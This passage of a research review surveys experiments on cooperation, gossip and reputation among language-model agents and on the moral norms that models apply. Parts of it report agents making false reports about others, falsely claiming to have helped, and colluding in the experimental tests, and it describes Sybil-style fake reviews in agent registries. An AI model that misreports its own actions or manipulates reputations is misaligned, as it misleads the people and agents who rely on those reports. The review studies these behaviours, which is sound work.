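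In principle, this chain is long enough for a donor to excuse a justified refusal. If A gave B very little, the donor can check whether B had given little to C. Vallinder and Hughes chose the chain with a norm of excusing such refusals in mind, and used it instead of a complete record because the models they tried seemed unable to use one.

Average holdings after round 12 served as the measure of cooperation. Because every gift doubles, this number climbs steeply with generosity. Applying the rules of the game to populations in which every donor gives the same share produces these averages:

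| Share given by every donor | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | about 3,480 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Moving from 50% to 75% multiplies the average by almost nine, so a graph of holdings makes modest differences in behaviour look very large. Agents who receive in the last round also end up richer than those who give. To stop this from deciding who survived, Vallinder and Hughes ran each generation's game twice, so that every agent received in the last round once, and averaged the scores.

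### Where generosity grew

Average holdings rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for GPT-4o or Gemini. Holdings fell in all five GPT-4o runs, though they were already so low that the drop was tiny in absolute terms. In several Gemini runs, holdings rose for a while and then collapsed. In the best run of each model, the average share that donors gave rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

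Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. First-generation donors gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that mutual defection is inevitable if a population's initial generosity is below some threshold.

This fits the theory, in which cooperation through reputation usually needs enough cooperators at the start. But with only five runs, the three successes would be the three that started out most generous one time in ten, even if initial generosity had no effect. A supplement plots ten more Claude runs, but the proposed threshold is based on the original five. A Claude run cost only $10.21, so researchers could cheaply start many populations at set levels of generosity and see which ones become cooperative.

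In a second version of the game, donors could also spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. With this option, Claude populations ended up richer on average, Gemini populations became much poorer, and GPT-4o populations changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65%, and Claude agents in 0.06%, which is only a handful of cases over five runs. Punishment this rare can hardly explain Claude's improvement, but the threat of it might, since each agent's prompt included a warning that others could punish it too. The improvement might also be due to chance differences between runs.

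### How the strategies changed

Vallinder and Hughes print a strategy from a randomly selected Claude agent in the first generation and another from the tenth. With the recipient's last donation as A and the two earlier ones in the chain as B and C, their main rules are:

| | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First donation | 40% | 62% |
| Later donations | the average of A, B and C | 76% of A, plus 19% of B, plus 5% of C, plus 19 points |
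| Limits | 10% to 70% | 28% to 89% |
| If A is below 24% | no special rule | 47% minus A's shortfall, but at least 25% |

The later strategy also includes a small random adjustment and a slow increase over time. For a recipient with a chain of 60%, 50% and 50%, the first rule gives 53% and the second 77%.

If everybody gives 40%, the first rule keeps donations at 40%. The second raises them to 59%, and they keep climbing until they reach the cap.

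The second rule also makes generosity more profitable. Suppose an agent and its next donor each hold 100 units, and the agent gives 10 more than it had planned. Under the first rule, the next donor gives 3.3 more, which doubles to 6.7, so the agent loses by giving more. Under the second, the next donor gives 7.6 more and the agent receives 15.2. The next donor has usually just received a gift and so holds more than the agent did. This raises the agent's return under both rules, but not enough to make extra giving profitable under the first when donations are around half. A selfish agent would have good reason to give in a population that followed the second rule, but no population consisted entirely of agents with this strategy.

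The rule handles justified refusals badly, though. Suppose A gave 30% and C gave 50%. If B had given 80%, the donor gives A about 60%. If B had given only 10%, A gets about 46%. Under both simple standing and stern judging, A would be treated more leniently in the second case, because B deserved little. This rule instead gives A less because B gave little. It is closer to image scoring than to any of the leading eight norms. The other two tenth-generation Claude strategies in the paper also put 85% or 90% of the weight in their averages on the recipient's own last donation.

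When Vallinder and Hughes cut the visible chain to one donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and its slight growth among Gemini agents disappeared. They suggest that the longer chain may allow more complex norms, or may just give a donor a better idea of how generous the population is. The printed strategy favours the second explanation, since it uses B and C as extra samples of what others give. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern for any model.

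Giving models a longer history can make them cooperate less. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the length of the history and measured how often models cooperated in four social dilemmas. In one of them, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, cooperated 84% of the time with a history length of 1, about as often with 3, and under 2% of the time with 80. In another, it cooperated every time at all three lengths.

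GPT-4o's strategies also became more elaborate, but less generous. The first-generation example starts by giving 20%. The tenth-generation example starts by giving 6%, adjusts separately for generous and stingy chains, and never gives more than 42%.

### Selection or rewriting?

Claude's rise could have come from selection, if generous agents tended to finish among the richest six, or from the newcomers, if Claude tends to make any strategy it rewrites more generous. Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both. More generous agents did better in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run, though they call this effect quite weak. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Without a control for rewriting, the experiment can't separate the two causes.

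*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced agents that went bankrupt. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, the experimenters removed and copied agents at random, so correct answers brought no advantage. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That increase wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half the increase under selection. A donor game in which six randomly chosen agents survived would show how much of Claude's growing generosity depended on selection.

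The prompts also complicate the interpretation of these results. Vallinder and Hughes told agents to finish with as many units as possible, which makes giving harder to dismiss as politeness. But most of the prompt for writing a strategy explains the chain of past donations, with a worked example. Although the prompt states no norm, this strongly suggests that past donations matter, and a model that has read about reciprocity needs little more prompting to use it. Vallinder and Hughes didn't search widely for other wordings, which might have favoured different models. Every population also ran on a single model, and a Claude agent might have fared quite differently among GPT-4o agents.

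### The problem of the last round

If everyone knows when a game will end, cooperation should break down. A selfish donor in round 12, the last round, can't get anything back, so it refuses to help. Donors in round 11 can then expect no help later, so they refuse too, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. On this view, the Claude agents cooperated only because they hadn't thought the game through.

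Vallinder and Hughes reply that the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. The instructions did mention a "final round", so agents could tell that the game would end, but not when. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, call this distinction crucial for cooperation between rational players in repeated games, and their benchmark uses a biased coin to decide whether another round follows. Under the tenth-generation rule above, an extra unit given brings back 1.52 units if the game continues, so an agent that doesn't know when the game will end gains on average by giving if the chance of another round is above about 66%.

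The reply deals with what agents can work out, but selection doesn't depend on what they know. Every game lasted 12 rounds, so a strategy that cut its donations in the last two would have finished richer and had a better chance of surviving, even if the agent that wrote it had guessed. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation came close, raising its percentages every three rounds until round 15 and lowering them afterwards, but the game ended before the decrease began. A run produced only 66 strategies, and with more generations some agent might well have made a luckier guess.

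### Do stronger models cooperate more?

Several later studies suggest that reasoning makes models less generous. In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before its members shared it equally. With all seven in one pot, a token contributed returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Agents could also choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The last five rows are reasoning models:

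| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, so more reasoning did not consistently reduce contributions. The high-effort version of o3-mini and o1-preview had only one run each. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed less than GPT-4o and was less likely to punish others for breaking norms.

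Neither result shows that reasoning models would do badly if agents had reputations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new identifiers every round, so none could build a reputation for generosity, and a selfish player outside the sanctioning group should contribute nothing. The reasoning models may have understood these incentives better. That would fit the finding by Zhu and colleagues that such models tend to give when a reputation is at stake.

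Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models, with and without reasoning, and all of them defected in one-shot dilemmas. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperating player gives up 1 and the other player gains 2, the same ratio as in the donor game. They then added ways of making cooperation more rewarding, including a record of each player's past behaviour. With these in place, selection for high payoffs increased cooperation. Contracts and third-party mediators worked best. Cooperation from repeated play fell drastically when partners kept changing.

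If newer models no longer give to strangers by default, they might start below the threshold that Vallinder and Hughes propose and never reach the point where a good reputation is worth having. But some recent models cooperate more often. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The four frontier Anthropic models were within 2.5 percentage points of each other. OpenAI's two newest small models had rates of at most 6.3%, but comparing small models with frontier ones can't separate the effect of size from that of developer.

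Direct reciprocity seems to survive selection more easily. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds with the same partner. They put four agents of each kind into a population and let the more successful kinds replace the others until only one kind was left. The aggressive kind took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When 10% of moves went wrong at random, it took over in 15% to 37%. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy made the aggressive strategies more competitive, largely because they then cooperated more.

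GPT-4o did well in that game, though in the donor game its agents had become stingier in every run with changing partners. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, two newer Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Mini. Aggression won in 2% to 27% of the balanced, error-free runs, so the cooperative bias persisted in the newer models. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game, so a developer's rank in one game is evidently little help in predicting how its next model will rank in another.

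Large anonymous groups do much worse. In Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users chose among three current small models and between selfish and collective instructions, and copied users who earned more. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games tested, and the groups achieved 4% to 23% of the possible welfare, compared with 57% to 91% for groups of four. An early version of the paper reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when told to put themselves first, but the revised version compares only current models. The agents had no individual reputations in these games, and Willis and colleagues recommend reputational mechanisms as one remedy.

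Reputation can still influence a current model. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) offered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a choice much like the donation game, in which it could give up some of its preferred tasks so that another model got a larger number of its own preferred tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more often when its actions were public, but it became much less willing to give anything up in a repeated version of the evaluation.

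## Can gossip among machines replace a central reputation record?

In most of the experiments so far, agents got their information about one another from an outside source, either a central judge that scored everyone or an experimenter's log that showed each donor what its recipient had done before. Zhu and colleagues gave their language-model agents no such source. Only the recipient saw whether the donor helped, and the other agents depended on what the recipient told them.

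### When talk is enough in theory

Zhu and colleagues first worked out what self-interested agents would do if each alternated between giving and receiving and no pair met twice. The agents value a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. This fraction is called the discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient agent.

If the agents know how many rounds there will be, they can reason backward from the last one and refuse to help in every round, even if all acts are public. They also refuse in an endless game if acts stay private, because nobody who could repay a donor learns that it helped.

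Help becomes possible when the game is endless and everyone can see every act. Suppose that all agents help until somebody refuses, and that nobody ever helps again afterwards. A donor that helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the one after, and so on. Discounting these payoffs and adding them up gives

(γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses gets 0 from then on, so helping is at least as good as refusing if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 with b = 5 and c = 1. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of payoffs from helping is about 198.

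Public gossip can replace direct observation of what donors do. The recipient announces what the donor did, and donors refuse to help any agent reported to have refused. As long as the reports are true, a donor faces the same choice as when its acts are public, and the same condition applies.

It is less clear why recipients would report honestly. In this equilibrium, an agent's income depends on what others say about it, not on what it says about them, so a recipient has nothing to gain or lose by lying. This indifference is formally enough to sustain honest reporting in equilibrium, but a small bribe would be enough to make a recipient lie. It is also still an equilibrium for every donor to refuse to help, because a good reputation is worthless if donors ignore the reports.

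The gossip rule also shares a flaw with image scoring that the proof does not address. If a donor follows the rule and refuses to help a known defector, the defector can truthfully report the refusal, and the donor never gets help again. A report that included the reason for the refusal would solve the problem, but the defector is the only witness and has little reason to write one. Later donors would have to check earlier messages about the defector to work out why the donor refused.

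### Five tones and a public log

The prompts in the experiments describe each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. After an encounter, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a message of fewer than 150 words about the donor. The message goes into a permanent log, which later donors read before deciding.

Zhu and colleagues call this system decentralised, which is true of the judging. But the log is effectively a central record, because every agent can read every message, no message disappears, and the agents keep the same names.

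Nine agents played, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. Nine agents make 36 different pairs, so a run ended after 36 encounters, in which each agent was the donor four times. The game was endless only in the agents' instructions. These are the average shares of encounters in which the donor helped, over five runs:

| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known last round, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
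| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as chat models and the other four as reasoning models. Six of the eight never helped without gossip, but with gossip all eight helped in most encounters. The figures for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are rough, with standard errors of 0.16 to 0.24, because results varied a lot between runs of the same model.

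The prompts pointed the agents in this direction. They included a reminder that future agents might act on past messages and an explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Leaving out the explanation lowered LLaMA's figure to 0.58 and Kimi's to 0.46, raised Gemini's to 0.91, and changed the other five models' figures by no more than 0.04.

The form of the game mattered more for some models. In a version with gossip where both partners choose at once, LLaMA helped only 17% of the time and Gemini 23%, although the payoffs for helping were the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still helped every time.

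### Help that doesn't pay

GPT-4o Mini's 96% in the game with a known last round makes no sense for a selfish agent, since gossip can't make helping profitable there. Changing the discount factor gives another test. If γ is 0.1, the 5 units that an agent can hope for in the next round are worth only 0.5 now, which is less than the 1 it has to pay. The share of encounters with help, always with gossip, was:

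| Model | γ = 0.1 (helping doesn't pay) | γ = 0.5 (helping pays) | γ = 0.99 (helping pays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini behave roughly as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o Mini ignores the discount factor. GPT-4o Mini helped much less often when there was no gossip, so it doesn't simply help everyone. It seems to respond to having an audience without accounting for whether the audience can ever repay it.

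Zhu and colleagues don't test where this habit comes from. Besides the models' trained agreeableness, the prompt may contribute, since it calls the two choices "cooperate" and "defect", words that aren't neutral to a model trained on human text. Whatever the cause, this help comes from training, not reciprocity, and a developer could accidentally remove it in the next version of the model.

Some models made the opposite mistake. A Gemini agent explained its refusal by saying that the game offered no way to build a reputation, although it could have earned one through gossip.

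Chat and reasoning models do not divide neatly in their behavior. Kimi often helped when helping was not in its interest, and two of the four chat models never helped without gossip. DeepSeek-V3.1 gives the fairest comparison because it can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. In the endless game, both versions refused every time without gossip and helped nearly every time with it. They differed more at γ = 0.1, where the chat version still helped 27% of the time.

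### Defectors and liars

Agents sometimes made false reports even when nobody had told them to lie. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused. A Qwen agent accused a donor that had helped it, and urged others to withhold help until the donor changed its behavior. Neither agent had anything to gain, so these were probably errors. Cooperation mostly continued despite them.

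Zhu and colleagues then added agents that tried to exploit the others. One always refused to help and posted no messages. It could still get help early on, but the regular agents helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated.

In another test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the two liars. An agent never meets the same partner twice, so it can't use its own experience to decide whether a partner deserves help, but it can use that experience to judge the messages. If it helps someone and then finds a message in the log accusing it of refusing, it knows that the accuser is unreliable.

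In one version of the game, donors could also post reports about themselves. The strong reasoning models kept helping and mostly told the truth. Weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed they had. This lowered their payoffs in the long run, presumably because the log also contained the recipient's account.

These results are encouraging for a small, closed group. But there were only two colluding liars, who couldn't open more accounts, and the honest agents weren't competing with one another. In a market, an agent could make money by speaking badly of a rival, so the recipient would no longer be indifferent between telling the truth and lying.

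### Ones, zeros and a shared language

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by replacing each message with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the prompt didn't explain what the digits meant. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

Without an explanation, one agent may use 1 to report help and another may use it to report a refusal. Each agent is the donor only four times, so a population has little chance to settle on a code by trial and error. The Lausanne robots needed generations of selection to agree on what a blue light meant. Praise and criticism don't need such a period, because the models learnt what these words mean before the game and the prompt also defines the five tones.

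Agents that gossip in English thus share a convention inherited from people before they first meet. It isn't a complete social norm, because two agents can agree that criticism lowers a reputation and still disagree about whether a donor deserves criticism for refusing to help a defector. With gossip, the witness makes that judgement, so the agents could in principle arrive at their own answer.

Full messages may have worked better than explained digits because a sentence can include the reason for a verdict. With a single digit, a justified refusal looks the same as a selfish one unless the witness chooses to report it as a 1. Or language models may simply make better use of sentences than of ones and zeros. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. A third version with fixed sentences, such as "refused a known defector", would have helped to do so.

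### Private opinions instead of a common log

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with no public log. Each of its 20 agents, which run on GPT-4o Mini, keeps its own opinion of the others as a short description and a score from −1 to 1. After an encounter, an agent revises its opinion of its partner, decides whether to stay in contact and may gossip about the partner to a listener. The listener then revises its own opinion of the partner and can cut ties with it.

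Opinions can differ under this arrangement, which caused serious trouble for the leading eight norms. The agents nevertheless cooperated well in three settings. One was a prisoner's dilemma, another was a voluntary scheme to save energy, and in the third an investor had to trust a partner to share the returns as promised. Ren and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

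| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputations but no gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points to cooperation once agents had opinions of their own. They could meet the same partners again and drop those that had exploited them, so they needed other agents' reports less. Much of this cooperation is probably direct reciprocity or a choice of better partners, and disagreement does little damage when agents rely mostly on what they have seen themselves. Some agents were also told to put the group's welfare first, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues wanted a test with only self-interested agents.

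An automatic classifier rated about 90% of the gossip in the energy scheme as positive, whereas Ren and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's gossip tends to be negative. The more often others talked about an agent, the better its reputation was. Gossip that is mostly praise gives poor warning of defectors, which may partly explain why removing it made little difference to the group.

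*Gossip Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that learn from reward. Their private opinions spread through a network that changes as agents regroup or move around, and there is no single score that everyone can consult. But the opinions also affect each agent's reward, so a good reputation is valuable by design, as it was in LR2. The method therefore doesn't test whether gossip alone can make a good reputation valuable.

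### Reputation schemes for deployed agents

Software agents have begun to buy services from one another, and they have to choose among providers they don't know. This is trade, but a seller resembles a donor when it accepts a higher cost to do good work because later customers may hear about it. Zhu and colleagues tested a market of this kind with six sellers and six buyers. Among agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o Mini, reviews barely changed the agents' average payoff.

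*ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for finding and trusting agents across organisations. It was developed for Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can open accounts, and provides public registries of agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks on their work. The identity and feedback registries went live on January 29, 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every record in these two registries up to May 13 on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found over 170,000 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback.

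Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback came without any evidence of a payment or a task, and the registry doesn't require any. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made a payment of the type agents usually use there.

An agent's owner can't review it, but can open a new account and review it from there. Posing as many parties in this way is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source, and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source isn't proof of fraud, since a company can openly fund many reviewers. But without the flagged feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no rating.

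False reports cost almost nothing. A single top rating, which cost $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. Destroying a good reputation is just as easy, because the registry accepts huge numbers and its built-in summary simply averages them. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The typical agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, so there was little to steal yet, and Xiong and colleagues did not establish that anyone had lost money.

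The ratings also lack an agreed meaning, like the unexplained digits in the laboratory. Some reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible, and averaging the two kinds of score is meaningless. The designers left labels open so that developers could record anything from response times to revenue. They warned against averaging everyone's feedback and expected others to build better filters, but Xiong and colleagues found that no general system for rating the reviewers existed yet.

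Requiring proof of payment would help, though a seller could still pay itself from a second account. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes ratings that depend on where the money came from. It treats past payments as a network and rates a provider by the paths that connect it to accounts the buyer already trusts. Payments among a thousand fake accounts add no path from the buyer to their group.

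Ramji and colleagues at the payments company Circle used records of 66 million agent transactions, worth $6.1 million, to simulate attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost the attacker 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on buyers with similar histories. An attack could still be worthwhile if it brought in more than it cost. *AgentValve* (2026) addresses this risk by limiting how much money fake identities can extract from a buyer, because a good score doesn't limit the buyer's losses if it turns out to be false.

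Under the Anduin scheme, two buyers can rate the same seller differently because they trust different accounts. This is less harmful than it was in the donation game. Buyers don't damage their own reputation by turning down a seller that others like, so a disagreement about one seller needn't spread.

Fake identities would be less useful if observers could tell who controlled each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a responsible person, so that observers can see when a hundred endorsements come from one owner's agents. Xiong and colleagues likewise want to limit each owner's influence instead of each account's. Somebody would then have to verify the owners, which would require a central record of identities even if the agents did all the judging.

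## Which norms do language models apply when they judge others?

In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, the language models had to decide for themselves whether a donor who refused to help a known defector deserved blame. Pires and colleagues measured how 21 models, released between 2023 and early 2025, judge such cases.

### Thousands of small stories

In one of their stories, the model knows two people, Omar and Alice, and recalls thinking badly of Alice when it last saw her with someone. Alice now asks Omar for money because she needs to eat, and Omar chooses not to help. The model must judge Omar in one word, "good" or "bad".

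Pires and colleagues generated every combination of five wordings, nine situations, 16 names, two actions and two reputations for the recipient. The names make 16 × 15 = 240 pairs of donor and recipient, so each mix of action and reputation has 240 × 5 × 9 = 10,800 stories. These are the percentages that 11 of the models called good:

| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
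|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 3.2 | 100 | 31.1 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 2.9 | 100 | 52.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| Grok 2 | 100 | 0 | 72.3 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 2.5 | 62.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 |
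| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1 | 0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 83.5 |

Almost all the models agree about good recipients. The exception is Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that approves of nearly everything.

The 21 models differ in how they judge the treatment of recipients with bad reputations. Fifteen approve of helping such a recipient in more than 95% of stories. Apart from Llama 2 7B, those fifteen fall between image scoring, which condemns every refusal to help, and simple standing, which excuses refusing a bad recipient. They approve of such a refusal 3% to 73% of the time. Gemma 2 27B falls between image scoring and shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to stern judging.

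In most model families, the newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. But models from the same developer can apply different norms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet excused refusals to help a recipient with a bad reputation more than four times as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

Details that are not part of the theory also changed the models' judgments. Across the models, changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted approval by up to almost 10%. On average, models were more lenient towards a woman who refused to help a man than towards a man who refused to help a woman. The situation described in the story had a larger effect. When the story specified the help and its cost, models were almost 40% less likely to excuse refusing a bad recipient than when the help was unspecified.

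This is understandable, because the stories never explain why the recipient has a bad reputation. In the donation game, a bad reputation comes from earlier acts of helping or refusing, but in the stories Alice might have done anything, and letting her go hungry may seem too harsh. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, especially when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left those replies out, so the 62.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers only the donor refusals it judged.

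### From verdicts to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then calculated how much cooperation each norm would support. Their model has 100 agents, each an unconditional helper, a defector or a discriminator. The value of b is five times c. After each encounter, every bystander judges the donor by the norm measured in one language model. An entry of 62% means a bystander calls the donor good with a probability of 0.62. Agents tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random. Donors who intend to help fail 1% of the time, and observers misremember 1% of reputations. The agents represent people who adopt a language model's opinions, but the calculation would be the same for programs that did so.

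Under public assessment, donors helped in about 96% of encounters when the norm was near stern judging, 75% when it was near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. Most of the language models' norms produced helping rates between 50% and 75%.

The table shows roughly why. Suppose every donor is a discriminator, and an agent receives help, on average, once for each time it is a donor. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent gains by helping if doing so raises its chance of a good name by more than 20 percentage points. For discriminators to do well, agents should gain by helping good recipients but not bad ones. The first two columns must therefore differ by more than 20 points, and the third can't exceed the fourth by more than 20.

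Only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 meet both conditions. Llama 2 7B fails the first, because a donor gains just 15 points by helping a good recipient, and its norm supported no cooperation. Most of the others fail the second. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, a donor loses 82 points by refusing to help a defector, the same flaw that image scoring has. Grok 2 misses the 20-point limit by less than two points and still supported a high level of cooperation, so the limit isn't exact.

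GPT-4o supported little cooperation even though its norm looks similar to simple standing. Pires and colleagues attribute this to its occasional approval of donors who refuse to help good recipients. It approved of these donors 19.7% of the time, so a defector surrounded by good agents would have a good reputation about that often.

Llama 3.3 70B did best under public assessment, but cooperation under its norm fell to nearly zero when assessment was private. An observer using this norm who thinks the recipient is good approves of 100% of donors who help and 2.2% of those who refuse. If the observer thinks the recipient is bad, it approves of 26.5% of donors who help and 82.6% of those who refuse. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will therefore usually disagree about the donor too, and the disagreement spreads as it does under pure stern judging.

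Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts hardly depend on the recipient, and its norm supported moderate cooperation whether assessment was public or private. In this population model, only norms near image scoring sustained substantial cooperation when opinions were private. That cooperation level is a long-run average over a changing population, so it doesn't show that image scoring is stable. But the trend towards simple standing in newer language models is therefore an improvement only where agents share a record or talk enough to agree.

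The private case may exaggerate how much agents using the same language model would disagree. The calculation treats each observer's verdict as independent, but the percentages come from varying the names, wording and situation. Pires and colleagues also ran the language models at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers. Agents that ask the same model exactly the same question would therefore usually get the same answer. They would disagree more if each described the event in its own words, or if they used different models.

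### Asking for a better norm

Pires and colleagues tried to steer four of the models by adding a sentence to every story. One version stated that the goal was to maximize cooperation and that the verdict could influence whether others help. Another asked the model to consider whether its verdict clearly rewarded cooperative behaviour and discouraged the opposite. The other two asked it to imagine being in the donor's position, or to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged the way it did. Each cell gives the percentage of donors called good for helping a bad recipient, then for refusing one:

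| Model | No instruction | Maximize cooperation | Reward cooperation | Donor's position | If everyone judged this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 / 70 | 87 / 44 | 64 / 30 | 61 / 68 | 47 / 43 |
| Phi-4 | 100 / 53 | 100 / 48 | 100 / 37 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 / 1 | 83 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 / 21 | 100 / 15 | 100 / 15 | 100 / 14 | 100 / 15 |

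The instruction to maximize cooperation moved all four models towards image scoring. This shift would probably backfire if reputations were public. Gemini 1.5 Pro originally gave donors a slightly better reputation for refusing a bad recipient than for helping one. After the instruction, refusing lowered their score by 43 points, so discriminators would damage their own reputations by refusing defectors. The shift could help under private assessment, where norms close to image scoring work best.

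The question about everyone judging alike cut Llama 3.1 8B's approval of people who help good recipients from 85% to 2%, so almost nobody could have earned a good reputation. Qwen2.5 7B's judgments barely changed under any of the instructions. A developer would have to test a steering prompt on each model, and again after each update.

All four instructions described a goal or a way of thinking and left the model to find a suitable norm. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave more direct advice in a harder setting, where a donor's act affects a whole group.

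### One bad member of the group

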